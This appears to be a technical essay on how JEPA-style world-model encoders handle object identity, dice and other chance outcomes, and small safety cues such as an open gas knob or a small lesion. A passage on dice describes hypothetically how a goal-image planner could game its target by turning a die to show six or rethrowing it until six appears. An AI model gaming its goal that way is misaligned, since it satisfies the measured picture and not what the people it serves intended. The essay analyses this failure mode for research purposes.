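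Location can help even without continuous tracking. In a simulation, Kargın added a bonus to each dwarf's similarity score:

$$\text{score} = \text{similarity} + \lambda e^{-d/200}$$

Here $d$ is the distance in metres between the statue and the user, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to location. For a user 25 metres from the right statue, adding location raised DINOv2's accuracy from 93.4% to 98.7%. Choosing the nearest statue without looking at the photograph was right 75.1% of the time. For two identical mugs, the similarity term would be equal, so only location could distinguish them.

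Object-centric models seem well suited to this problem, because they produce a separate latent for each object instead of one for each patch. Suppose a predicted scene contains objects with latents $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and the goal picture contains objects with latents $g_1, \dots, g_n$. The planner has to decide which predicted object corresponds to which object in the picture, and an obvious method is to choose the pairing $\pi$ with the lowest total distance:

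$$\text{cost} = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| s_i - g_{\pi(i)} \|$$

If two mugs look identical, swapping them leaves this cost unchanged. A model could instead number each object when it first appears and keep that number as the object moves. The planner could then distinguish the mugs, but someone would still have to say which number the mug in the photograph has.

Research on object-centric latents has mostly dealt with an easier question. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) trains an image encoder so that its patch latents show which patches belong to the same object. That would help a planner separate two mugs that overlap in the picture, but not tell which of them was on the desk yesterday. The encoder also isn't a world model. The paper also tracks objects through the DAVIS videos, but following an object from frame to frame is much easier than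 recognising it after a day out of sight.

Some household systems store this information outside the encoder. *EgoAsk* (2026) uses smart glasses to ask people about the things they are handling. If someone says a cup is theirs and they drink their morning coffee from it, the system stores this in a memory that a robot can use later. *CarryOn* (2026) gives its robot a record of where things are, which the user can correct. Such a record only helps if it affects the choice of plan, and a planner that compares the predicted latent with the goal picture's latent doesn't use it.

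### People

General encoders retain some information about faces. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it reported that the model could pick the right name for a photograph of a celebrity 59% of the time from a list of 100 names, and 43% from a list of 1,000. Captions often name celebrities, so these results are weak evidence of how well CLIP distinguishes strangers. ILIAS doesn't measure this either, because its researchers blurred or cropped out the faces in the photographs they collected.

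The resolution of a robot's camera image may matter more than the model's training when the robot has to recognise a particular person. If a standing adult fills the height of a 256-pixel frame, the face is about 35 pixels high, or roughly two patches, while the clothes cover many more. If the goal image shows someone in a blue coat, a planner that compares latents might well treat a stranger in the same coat as a closer match than the right person in a green one.

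Mistaking one person for another is a different kind of error from mistaking one mug for another. A robot that brings the wrong mug wastes a minute of its owner's time and can go back for the right one. If it gives one patient's medicine to another who looks similar, it harms someone who had no part in the request, and giving the medicine to the right patient afterwards doesn't undo that harm. DINOv3 mistook 7.7% of missing statues for others, an error rate that would be alarming on a hospital ward.

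People are not interchangeable in the way that mugs are. Most owners of two identical new mugs will happily drink from either, but medicine prescribed for one identical twin is not for the other, however alike they look. History therefore nearly always matters for people, but only occasionally for mugs.

This doesn't mean encoders should keep as much as possible about faces. Many people would object to a household robot that could recognise every visitor, and most chores don't require it. A hospital robot could check patients' wristbands instead of their faces, but it would then depend on its encoder's ability to read text.

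### When any mug would do

The opposite error is to require a particular mug when the person would have accepted any. A photograph always shows a particular mug, say a white one with a thin handle, and an encoder that keeps identity makes those features part of the goal.

Suppose the goal picture shows a white mug on a white desk, but only blue mugs are available. The planner will put a blue mug on the desk if that brings the latent closer to the goal than leaving the desk empty would. If the encoder is very sensitive to colour, an empty patch of white desk could be closer to the goal than a blue mug, and the planner would then leave the desk empty.

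PushT's scoring has a version of this problem. The task is to move the block to its place in the goal picture, but the picture also shows the pusher. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) explains that the official success criterion also requires the pusher to end up where the picture shows it, so a plan that puts the block in exactly the right place fails if the pusher is elsewhere. The paper therefore also reports a measure that considers only the block, which is closer to what most people would mean by the task.

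As long as the pictured mug is within reach, a robot can satisfy both kinds of user by fetching that one. Someone who wanted any mug loses nothing except perhaps some time, if the robot has to empty a cupboard to get at it. The conflict arises when the pictured mug is missing. People who wanted any mug would then like a substitute, and people who wanted their own would rather hear that the robot couldn't find it. If a fraction $p$ of users want that particular mug, and the robot has only the picture to go on, it makes the right choice at most

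$$\max(p,\, 1-p)$$

of the time. For $p = 0.5$, that is no better than tossing a coin, and a better encoder doesn't change it.

The two mistakes may not be equally bad. CarryOn instructs its robot never to substitute another object for the target, because handling the wrong object can't be undone, whereas a report that the object is missing is quick to make and easy to correct. This rule is sensible for someone's medicine or house keys, but it makes a guest who only wants coffee wait while the robot reports that a particular mug is in the dishwasher, even though any mug would do.

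Training the encoder to ignore such differences would help the guest but harm the owner. The same person may also want their own mug on Monday and any clean mug on Tuesday, and use the same photograph for both requests. A frozen encoder gives that photograph the same latent both times.

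## Dice, cards and other chance outcomes

Suppose a household robot is helping two people play a board game. No model can predict which face of the die will come up until somebody throws it. Once the die lands, the face is visible and the next move depends on it. The ripples on LeCun's pond are just as unpredictable, but people don't make ripples to use the outcome, as they do when they throw a die.

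### Acting on a throw, preserving it or obtaining it

The players might ask the robot for quite different things.

| What they want | Example | Can the robot do it honestly? |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the outcome | Move a piece four squares after a four | Yes, if it can read the face |
| Preserve the outcome | Clear the table but leave the die as it fell | Yes, if it can read the face |
| Obtain an outcome | Make the table match a picture in which the die shows a six | Only by luck |

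Any planner that works from a goal picture has trouble acting on a die roll, because one picture can't express the rule "move as many squares as the die shows". Someone could photograph the board after each of the six possible moves, but the robot would still have to read the die to choose the right photograph. If its encoder discards the number rolled, the robot will choose correctly about one time in six.

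To preserve the throw, the robot has to detect when it has changed it. Suppose it lifts the die to wipe the table and puts it back with a different face up. An encoder that drops the face gives both results the same latent, so the planner doesn't penalize the mistake. An encoder that keeps the face prevents this if the goal picture shows the current throw. But a picture of a tidy table probably dates from another day. If the die shows a two in the picture and a four on the table, a planner that uses the second encoder may turn the die to match the picture and spoil the game.

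A goal picture that shows a six rewards cheating more directly. A fair throw gives a six one time in six, however the arm moves. But the planner plans again after every action, so if the die lands on a two, the latent cost stays high and the robot may throw again. It would get a six within ten throws 84% of the time. Turning the die over with the gripper is quicker and nearly certain to work. A placed six looks the same as a thrown one and, as with the two identical mugs, only their histories differ. An encoder that left out the die's face would remove the incentive to cheat, but then the robot couldn't move the pieces.

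### The average face

It is easy to calculate why training might drop the face. Represent each face by six numbers, with a 1 in the position for that face and 0 everywhere else. This is called a one-hot code. A four, for example, is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Before the throw, all six codes are equally likely, so the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, which has 1/6 in every position. Its error is

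$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 + 5\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \tfrac{25}{36} + \tfrac{5}{36} = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

The error is 5/6 whichever face comes up, because the average is equally far from all six faces. A predictor that always guessed a six would have no error one time in six and an error of 2 otherwise, which averages 5/3, twice as much. Training therefore favors predicting a die that shows no particular face. With the L1 distance that V-JEPA 2 uses, the best prediction is six zeros, and the error is always 1.

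The 5/6 is the leftover variance from the earlier derivation, and a better predictor can't reduce it. But if the encoder stops distinguishing the faces, all six targets become the same and this part of the loss falls to zero. An anti-collapse term may then require the representation to vary with something else, and the positions of the pieces, which are much easier to predict, would satisfy the term.

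For $n$ equally likely outcomes, the error is $1 - 1/n$, which is 1/2 for a coin, 5/6 for a six-sided die and 51/52 for a card from a full pack. Keeping the card in the representation therefore adds only a little more error than keeping the die roll.

Unlike a die roll, a face-down card already has a fixed value, which the robot could see by lifting a corner. Until it does, the card is just as random to the predictor. Cards already on the table narrow the possibilities slightly, since the next card can't be any of them. Remembering one seen card reduces the error from 51/52 to 50/51, a difference of about 0.0004. That difference would matter to a card counter, but it is so small that training does little to make the predictor remember the card.

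### Once the die has landed

The error of 5/6 applies only if the context ends before the throw. If the context includes a frame in which the die has already landed, and nobody touches it before the target frame, the predictor can copy the face forward. The error is then zero, and dropping the face from the representation would not lower it.

Real videos contain both kinds of example. Suppose the players throw the die every 30 seconds, and training uses pairs of frames one second apart. About one pair in thirty has a throw in between. If the predictor can tell when a throw is coming, keeping the face adds about

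$$\tfrac{1}{30} \times \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.028$$

to the average error. The face is then more predictable than the parcel's position in the earlier example, with an $R^2$ of about 0.97 compared with 0.9. If the frames are 30 seconds apart, every pair has a throw in between, and the cost goes back up to 0.83. The die is equally random in both cases. Masks can also hide the landed die, as V-JEPA's do when it lies inside a block that they cover in every frame.

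Training also favors an encoder that keeps the die's face, because the face can help predict the next move. After a four, for example, a piece usually moves four squares. The same effect appears in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, in which a random light determined which photograph would change. With dice, the effect depends on training videos that show people playing by the rules, and on a context that includes the rolled die but not yet the move.

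### Chance outcomes in game-playing programs

Game-playing programs had to deal with dice before JEPAs did. MuZero, from DeepMind, learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible moves. The model predicts the quantities the search uses, which are the rewards, the value of each position and the moves worth considering, without reconstructing the board. But the original version is deterministic and predicts exactly one state after each move, so it works for Go but not for backgammon, where the next position also depends on dice.

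*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits each turn into two steps. The player's move leads to an afterstate, the situation after the move but before the chance outcome. The chance outcome then leads to the next state.

The puzzle game 2048 shows the difference. The player slides numbered tiles across a grid of 16 cells, and equal tiles merge. The grid after the slide is called the afterstate. The game then adds a tile to a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1 (Guei, 2022, *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*). An afterstate with ten empty cells can therefore lead to 20 different grids.

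Stochastic MuZero learns chance codes for these outcomes rather than being given a list of them, as Schrittwieser (2022), one of the researchers, explains in a blog post. During training, an encoder assigns a one-hot code to what happened next. A second network learns to predict the probability of each code from the afterstate alone. A third takes the afterstate and a code and returns the next state. Given the code, the next state is no longer random, so the third network doesn't have to average different outcomes.

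The program has no access to future outcomes during play, so it samples codes according to their predicted probabilities. Its search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the program chooses a move, and chance nodes, where it samples a code, so it doesn't plan as though it could choose the dice roll.

Schrittwieser reports that in the game 2048, Stochastic MuZero was much stronger than MuZero and also beat earlier programs that had been given the rules. Guei's program later averaged 625,377 points, the highest of any learning-based program, using a search based on the known tile probabilities. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a strong conventional program, while searching far fewer positions. Hecate He (2022) writes in Synced, a technology site, that Stochastic MuZero significantly outperformed MuZero in games of chance and matched or beat AlphaZero,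 which is given the rules in advance.

In backgammon, the model's predictions over its learned codes covered 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice if their order doesn't matter. In Go, which involves no chance, the predictions shrank to a single outcome.

Chance codes can also represent things that aren't random. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021), which used an earlier version of the idea, treated a chess opponent as part of the environment, so the codes represented the opponent's possible replies.

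Later programs mostly kept the basic design. Guei greatly reduced the computation needed for training by combining Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, a more efficient search method. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a related program that also has afterstates and sampled outcomes. DreamerV3, a world model for many kinds of task, also uses one-hot codes for the random part of its state, but it learns partly by reconstructing the image.

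These programs show that a model can represent dice without predicting pixels. But MuZero is trained to predict rewards and good moves, and it would get both wrong if it ignored the dice. A JEPA's training loss includes neither, so the success of chance codes in backgammon doesn't show that a JEPA would learn to represent which face a die lands on.

### A stochastic z for JEPAs

LeCun's design represents chance with a latent variable, z, which his fourth criterion keeps as small as possible. In his example of the fork in the road, z determines which way the car goes, and it could also determine the face of a die. But for several years hardly anyone implemented z. In *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) point out that I-JEPA and V-JEPA instead use a fixed learned token and a marker for the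 position of the hidden patch. The marker gives the location of the missing content but no information about what it might be. One earlier method made the position random, but not the content.

Their own model, S-JEPA, makes z a list of 128 random numbers. Two small networks produce probability distributions for z. One, written $q$, receives the latents of both the context and the target, and supplies z during training. The other, $p$, receives only the context and supplies z afterwards, when the target isn't available. The loss is

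$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{mean}\|s_y - P(s_x, z)\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s_x, s_y)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. Without this term, z could copy the target, as in LeCun's thought experiment. The researchers prove that, on average, the KL divergence is at least as large as the information z carries about the target latent beyond what the context provides. The weight $\beta$, normally 0.01, sets how strongly the loss penalizes that information.

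Identifying which of a die's six equally likely faces came up takes $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ nats of information, so the KL term adds at least $0.01 \times 1.79 \approx 0.018$ to the loss. Without z, keeping the face adds 0.83. In the ideal case, z reduces the incentive to drop the face by a factor of about 46. The actual reduction would be smaller, partly because $p$ is a single Gaussian and can't exactly match six separate outcomes.

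Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained S-JEPA on ImageNet and compared it with I-JEPA. The scores below are for networks of the same size.

| Test | I-JEPA | S-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all labels | 77.5 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet, 1% of labels | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Counting objects | 85.6 | 89.4 |
| Estimating distance | 71.2 | 73.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 48.4 | 44.3 |

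S-JEPA is slightly better on most tests and clearly better at counting. The researchers write that the random z does not reduce the quality of the representation, but the four-point drop on iNaturalist, where small markings matter, is hard to reconcile with that claim. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The random z in S-JEPA's predictor works as the researchers intended. When they drew several values of z for the same context and turned the predictions into pictures, the pictures differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in regions like sky or grass. The spread of the predictions correlated only weakly with their errors, with a rank correlation of 0.33 across all patches and 0.16 within single images. S-JEPA uses one z for the whole image, which might make it harder to represent several dice separately. The researchers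 haven't tested it on video, games or robots.

### Planning with several possible futures

*VJEPA* (Huang, January 2026) instead has its predictor directly output a probability distribution over the target latent. The V stands for "variational", and the model isn't one of Meta's V-JEPA video models. Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe it as having a separate z, but Huang's equations define the predictor as above. The target encoder also outputs a distribution, and training draws a target from it. The loss is lower when the predictor gives that target a high probability. A KL term also penalises target distributions that are far from a standard Gaussian.

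Huang's experiments predict with a single Gaussian. If a die roll is encoded as a one-hot vector, the best Gaussian peaks at the average of the six vectors, which doesn't correspond to any face. Its spread shows that the outcome is uncertain, but not that there are exactly six possibilities. Huang acknowledges that a Gaussian may average distinct outcomes, such as a robot going left or right around an obstacle, and suggests mixtures of Gaussians as one remedy.

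Planning with only the average can also lead to bad decisions. Huang proves that it is safe if the cost is a squared distance and the uncertainty is Gaussian and the same for every action. With dice, the uncertainty depends on the action, because jolting the table makes the face random and leaving it alone doesn't. The expected cost of an action is

$$\operatorname{mean}\|s - s_g\|^2 = \|m - s_g\|^2 + \operatorname{variance}$$

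where $s$ is the resulting latent, $m$ is its average and $s_g$ is the goal latent. Suppose the players want a tidy table with the die still showing a four. Sweeping quickly puts everything in place but leaves the die on a random face. Sweeping carefully preserves the four but leaves a cup slightly out of place, at an invented cost of 1.

| Plan | Cost at the average | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
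| Sweep quickly | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Sweep carefully | 1 | 1 |

A planner that uses only the average sweeps quickly and usually spoils the throw. V-JEPA 2-AC makes one prediction per action, so it is vulnerable to the same kind of mistake.

Sampling futures avoids this only if the planner averages enough of them. Huang recommends averaging over samples, but the paper's planning algorithm draws one future for each candidate sequence of actions and picks the sequence that scores best. If the goal is a six and the candidates include 100 throws, at least one of them will almost certainly produce a sampled six. The planner then picks that throw, although the real die will show a six only one time in six. A planner that searched for the best value of z would be overoptimistic in the same way. Stochastic MuZero's chance nodes guard against this by sampling outcomes according to their probabilities,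 whether or not they suit the player.

Huang also tested how well VJEPA ignores noise. Each observation was 20 numbers that mixed a four-number signal with a slowly changing distractor. At the highest noise level, a linear probe recovered the signal from VJEPA's predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for a model that predicted the next observation and 0.93 for an ordinary JEPA. This is good evidence that latent prediction can filter out noise, though predicting a distribution didn't improve on the ordinary JEPA. But the distractor was designed to carry no useful information. Huang defines a nuisance as something independent of the future target, which also describes a die that no one on camera acts on.

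### A face that the encoder has removed

So z can reduce the pressure to drop the face, but it can't recover a face that the target encoder has already dropped. Suppose the target encoder gives the same latent $t$ to six photographs of the landed die that differ only in the face. In S-JEPA, the network $q$ receives only the context latent and $t$, so it produces the same distribution of z for a one as for a six. The predictor's target is also the same for all six. A thousand draws of z may give a thousand different predictions, but none of the differences between them correspond to the face.

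The KL term doesn't help, because it limits z, not the encoder's output. An ablation in S-JEPA's paper shows an extreme case. When the researchers removed both the running-average copy of the encoder and the rule that blocks adjustments through the target, the model correctly classified only about 1% of images from 100 categories, about the same as guessing, even though it had a working z throughout. VJEPA's KL term does apply to the target encoder's output, but it pulls every target toward the same standard Gaussian, so it doesn't train the encoder to keep six faces distinct.

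A die face can also be lost from z if the encoder represents it only weakly. If the differences between faces in the latent are a tenth of their one-hot size, the squared error from ignoring them falls from 0.83 to 0.0083. Encoding the face exactly in z still adds at least 0.018 to the loss, so leaving it out gives a lower loss.

Stochastic MuZero computes its codes from the next observation instead of from a target latent, so its codes can include a die face that an encoder like S-JEPA's has dropped. A JEPA that copied this would also need a training target that depends on the face, as the value of a backgammon position does. If the targets are the same for all six faces, knowing the face doesn't improve the prediction, and the KL term penalises including it in z.

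Engineers could add a random variable z to V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor without retraining the encoder. If the encoder distinguishes the die's faces, the predictor might learn to represent six possible landings instead of one blurred average. Otherwise, the robot won't be able to tell a four from a five even when the die is in front of its camera.

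## Small signs of condition: warning lights, cracks and lesions

Someone leaving for a week gives a household robot a photograph of their tidy kitchen as its goal. A second photograph could show the same kitchen, except that one knob on the gas hob is a few degrees open and gas is escaping from the unlit burner. If the picture shows 3 metres of kitchen across 256 pixels, each pixel covers about 12 mm. Turning a knob with a 2 cm pointer by 10 degrees moves the tip about 3.5 mm, less than a third of a pixel. Even if a 60 cm hob filled the picture, the tip would move only about one and a half pixels.

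Many signs of an object's condition, such as warning lights, cracks and lesions, cover few pixels but can matter a lot. The rest of the picture seldom determines their state.

| Cue | What it may mean | What the surroundings reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Gas knob slightly open | Gas is escaping | Nothing, if the burner is unlit |
| Red traffic light | Crossing is dangerous | A good deal, if other cars have stopped |
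| Hairline crack in a ladder | It will break under a person's weight | Nothing, until it breaks |
| Broken seal on a jar | The food has spoiled | Very little |
| Small spot on a chest X-ray | Early lung cancer | Very little, until it grows |

Manufacturers fit warning lights because an overheating machine can look the same as a healthy one.

The experiment by Levy and colleagues suggests that an encoder is most likely to keep the traffic light, because cars and pedestrians respond to it within seconds. Escaping gas has no visible effect in a clip of a few seconds, so the knob's position doesn't help predict the rest of the video.

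Most of these cues are also rare. Suppose that one training frame in a thousand shows an open knob, and that a latent is 1 when the knob is open and 0 when it's closed. If the context doesn't show the knob, the best prediction is 0.001, and the average squared error is also about 0.001, compared with 0.83 for a die. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the encoder to drop the knob's position, but also very little on it to learn the position, since a number that almost never changes adds almost nothing to the variance that an anti-collapse term requires. Average test scores wouldn't reveal that the encoder had missed the knob's position, because a model that always answered "closed" would be right 99.9% of the time.

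### Ultrasound and the case for ignoring noise

Medical imaging provides some of the best evidence for LeCun's side of the argument. Ultrasound images are full of speckle, a grainy pattern caused by interfering echoes. A model that reconstructs pixels has to reproduce the speckle, though the exact pattern carries almost no information about the patient's anatomy.

In *EchoJEPA*, Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues (2026) adapted V-JEPA 2 to ultrasound videos of the heart. They raised the frame rate from 4 to 24 frames a second because some heart movements last less than a tenth of a second. To isolate the effect of latent prediction, they trained one network to predict latents and another to reconstruct pixels, using the same architecture, the same 525,000 videos and the same computing budget for both. They then froze both encoders and trained identical probes on them.

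| Test | Latent prediction | Pixel reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blood pumped out per beat, average error | 5.97 points | 8.15 points |
| Pressure in the right ventricle, average error | 5.01 mmHg | 5.36 mmHg |
| Camera view identified, all labels | 85.5% | 40.4% |
| Camera view identified, 1% of labels | 57.6% | 21.9% |

Latent prediction did best on every test, and it identified the view more accurately with 1% of the labels than pixel reconstruction did with all of them. Speckle may not explain all of that gap. EchoPrime, an encoder trained on 12 million videos paired with medical reports, didn't have to reconstruct pixels, yet it identified the view only 42.1% of the time with the same kind of probe.

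This is a fair test of the design argument in a setting that suits it, since the unpredictable part of the picture is nearly useless. But Munim and colleagues measured three things that all depend on large structures or the movement of the whole heart. They leave finer tasks, such as outlining the valves, to future work. A small blood clot on a valve is as local as a grain of speckle, and these scores don't show whether the encoder would preserve it.

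### Small lesions in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays provide a more direct test of small cues. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested five frozen encoders on lesions that radiologists had marked with boxes. None is a JEPA, but three are from the related DINO family. The smallest lesions were calcifications, which typically measured 28 by 28 pixels in a 1,024 by 1,024 image, or 0.07% of its area.

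The researchers trained separate linear probes on each encoder's pooled latent, the average of all its patch latents, and the average of only the patch latents that overlap the lesion. The scores below are for calcifications. Each is the probability that the probe ranks a random example with a lesion above a random one without a lesion, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Encoder | Pooled latent | Average of all patches | Patches at the lesion |
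|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (trained on X-rays) | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| DINOv2 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| DINOv3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

For nodules and larger masses too, the patches at the lesion always scored higher, at 0.90 or above. The paper's title is therefore a little misleading, because the encoders kept much of the information about the lesions and lost it mainly when they summarised the image in a single latent. Training with captions or on medical images didn't prevent this loss.

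The last column probably overstates how well lesions can be detected from the patch latents, though. The probe used a radiologist's box to locate each lesion, and a working system wouldn't know the location in advance. The examples without a lesion were random regions of other X-rays, which might show a shoulder instead of a lung, so the probe could have scored well partly by recognising lung tissue.

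A separate test avoids part of this problem by inserting small artificial changes into normal X-rays at each encoder's own input resolution. For changes 16 or 32 pixels wide, the patches at the spot scored between 0.69 and 0.99, and the pooled latent between 0.51 and 0.90. A change 4 pixels wide was undetectable in both. (An earlier version of the test gave near-perfect patch scores even for 4-pixel blurs in the full-size image, which is hard to believe because shrinking the image for BiomedCLIP would have reduced the blur to less than a pixel.) So patch latents seem to preserve small cues much better than a pooled latent does, but a cue much smaller than a patch can disappear from both.

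Ordinary medical tests wouldn't have revealed the loss. The same pooled latents scored between 0.75 and 0.91 at detecting enlarged hearts, and adding small blurs or patterns hardly changed the results. An enlarged heart fills much of the image, so a hospital that chose an encoder by this test would learn little about how well the encoder detects small tumours.

### One patch among hundreds

A simple calculation shows why pooling is so damaging. Suppose that the pooled latent is the average of $N$ patch latents, that a lesion shifts one of them by $\delta$, and that ordinary differences between images make each patch vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the affected patch, the lesion's signal is $\delta/\sigma$ times the usual variation. In the pooled latent it is

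$$\frac{\delta/N}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{N}}$$

With 256 patches, the signal is 16 times weaker relative to the noise. Neighbouring patches tend to vary together, which makes the average noisier. Most pooled latents are not plain averages, and a network could learn to give more weight to the patch with the lesion, but only if its training rewarded detecting lesions.

Factories can use patch latents to find defects without knowing where to look. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) describes a system that does this using only a few pictures of good products. It stores the DINOv2 patch latents from those pictures in a memory bank. For each patch latent of a new product, the system computes the distance to the nearest one in the bank, which should be large where there is a scratch. It then combines these distances into a score for the whole image.

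How the patch distances are combined strongly affects how visible a crack is. Suppose 255 normal patches are each at distance 1 from the bank and one cracked patch is at distance 10. The average distance is 1.04, compared with 1 for an undamaged product, so the crack barely changes the average, but the largest distance rises from 1 to 10. A planner's latent cost adds up all the patches, as the average does, so the crack could easily be outweighed.

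This method suits a production line, where every good product looks nearly the same. In a kitchen, a new tea towel could be further from the memory bank than an open gas knob. The bank would also need pictures of the hob in use, so an open knob would match a stored patch. An open knob is dangerous when there is no flame above it, but the matching patch may not capture whether there is one.

Patch latents don't always contain enough information either. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) froze eight encoders and trained a linear layer on their patch latents to outline parts of X-rays. They scored the overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1. The encoders scored between 0.89 and 0.94 for the heart, but only between 0.22 and 0.43 for small cases of pneumothorax, in which air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall.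 The task is hard, since a network trained from scratch to outline pneumothorax reached only 0.48. But adjusting the encoders' weights significantly improved seven of the eight, so the frozen latents were part of the problem.

The same encoders seemed much better at detecting whether an X-ray showed pneumothorax at all, with scores of 0.87 to 0.96 on the probability scale used for the calcifications. Li and colleagues found that the encoders relied partly on chest tubes, which doctors insert to drain the air. About 77% of the patients with a small pneumothorax had a tube, compared with 11% of those without the condition. An encoder can therefore do well by capturing the tube, which is larger and easier to see than the thin layer of air. But a tube usually means that a doctor has already found the problem, and the system is most needed for patients who have no tube because nobody has noticed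 their pneumothorax.

Engineers are working on these weaknesses. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) combines patch latents with the pooled latent in a trained classifier, which generally did better than linear probes on six encoders. *SegDINO* (2026) adds information at several scales to DINOv3's latents and reports that this especially helps with small lesions. *B-MIM* (2026) instead trains a new encoder for CT scans, with vessels and small tumours in mind. The engineers on all three projects knew in advance what kind of detail mattered. Mur-Labadia and colleagues were not targeting particular details with V-JEPA 2.1, so they changed its training loss to improve local detail in general.

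### Planning with patches or with one latent

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the difference between patch and pooled latents affects what a robot does. Like V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM plans toward goal images with a frozen encoder, in this case DINOv2. One version of the world model predicted the patch latents of the next frame, and another predicted only the pooled latent. They tried each version on 50 goals per task in simulation.

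| Task | Patch latents | Pooled latent |
|---|---|---|
| Move through a maze | 98% | 96% |
| Pass through a door in a wall | 96% | 58% |
| Move a robot arm to a given pose | 92% | 60% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place (PushT) | 90% | 44% |

The pooled latent was good enough for the maze but did much worse at the other tasks. On two further tasks, with a rope and a pile of particles, using patch latents instead cut the planner's final distance from the goal by half for the rope and by two thirds for the particles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a single latent loses the spatial detail that manipulation needs. That seems right, but the patch version's latent is also many times larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of keeping locations from the benefit of a larger latent.

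These tasks depend on where things are, not on small signs of condition. The results are a good reason to use patch latents for planning, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. But a robot that has to turn off the gas would face a further difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal picture shows the knob closed and the robot's arm folded at its side. The encoder detects the open knob perfectly, and the knob contributes 10 to the latent cost. Reaching for it moves the arm into 20 patches and changes each by 5.

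| Moment | Knob | Arm | Latent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm folded, gas on | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hand at the knob, gas on | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Hand at the knob, gas off | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm folded, gas off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that looks one action ahead leaves the arm folded, because every first step toward the knob worsens the score. A planner that looks far enough ahead could find the complete sequence, but it searches by trial and error, and every incomplete attempt scores worse than doing nothing. The blocked drawer that V-JEPA 2-AC failed on posed the same kind of problem, with a cup instead of a knob.

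### Leaving the traffic light to a lower level

LeCun's reply to worries about lost details is to use more than one level of representation. In his position paper, he proposes a hierarchical JEPA. The first level keeps many details and predicts a short way ahead. The second takes the first level's latents as input, drops more detail and predicts further ahead.

His example is driving. A driver can predict accurately where the car will go over the next few seconds. Over a whole journey, the exact path depends on other cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, so nobody can predict it. But a driver who ignores these things can still predict the route and the approximate arrival time. The slides for LeCun's New York University seminar apply the idea to a trip from the university to Paris. The upper level plans to get to the airport and catch a flight, while the lower level finds a taxi and deals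 with traffic and obstacles.

The first encoder computes a detailed latent $s = E_1(x)$ from an observation $x$, and the second computes a more abstract latent $S = E_2(s)$ from $s$. Planning starts at the upper level, which searches for a sequence of abstract steps that minimises a cost $C(S)$ at the end of the task. Each step is a condition, such as being at the station by a certain time, and the lower level then searches for actions that meet it.

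Leaving the traffic light out of the upper level works well. A light that is red now will probably have changed several times before the car gets near it, so its present colour is useless for planning a half-hour journey. When the car arrives at the junction, the lower level can read the light from a fresh camera frame and only has to plan the next few seconds.

A condition like "be at the station by nine" favours driving through the red light, so something else has to make the lower level stop. If its world model is good enough, it could predict a collision with the crossing traffic. It could also use what LeCun calls guardrail costs, which are fixed penalties that apply alongside the task and appear at every level in his diagrams. In either case, its encoder has to keep the colour of the light in the representation.

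"Leave with the gas off" is a different kind of goal, because the knob's position is part of the final result. If the second encoder drops it, leaving with the gas on and leaving with it off have the same representation, and the upper level gives them the same cost. The lower level may represent the knob perfectly, but the upper level sets its conditions, and nothing would lead it to set one about the gas. LeCun suggests that optimising both levels together would be better than working strictly from the top down. That doesn't solve this problem, because none of the costs in the combined search would depend on the knob.

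The upper level might still keep the knob. LeCun would drop details there because they are hard to predict far ahead, but a knob that nobody touches stays in the same position for weeks, which makes it much easier to predict than a traffic light. Predictability doesn't guarantee that a detail is kept, though, since Sobal's moving dot was predictable and the JEPAs still lost it.

Another option is to compare the detailed latents as well, by computing part of the final cost from $s$ instead of $S$. The lower level can't predict a whole week, but it could make this comparison just before the owner leaves, when only the next few seconds matter. Other differences in the detailed latent could then outweigh a difference in the knob, as they can for a planner with one level.

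A guardrail is probably the best answer for gas. An engineer can foresee the danger, train a detector for open knobs and add a penalty whenever one is open without a flame. This works only for details that somebody thought of beforehand. The kitchen photograph might show the window open a few centimetres so that the cat can get in. If the engineer has added a guardrail that penalises open windows in an empty house, the robot will close the window and the cat won't be able to get in.

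## An experiment in which a world model lost the objects it was asked to move

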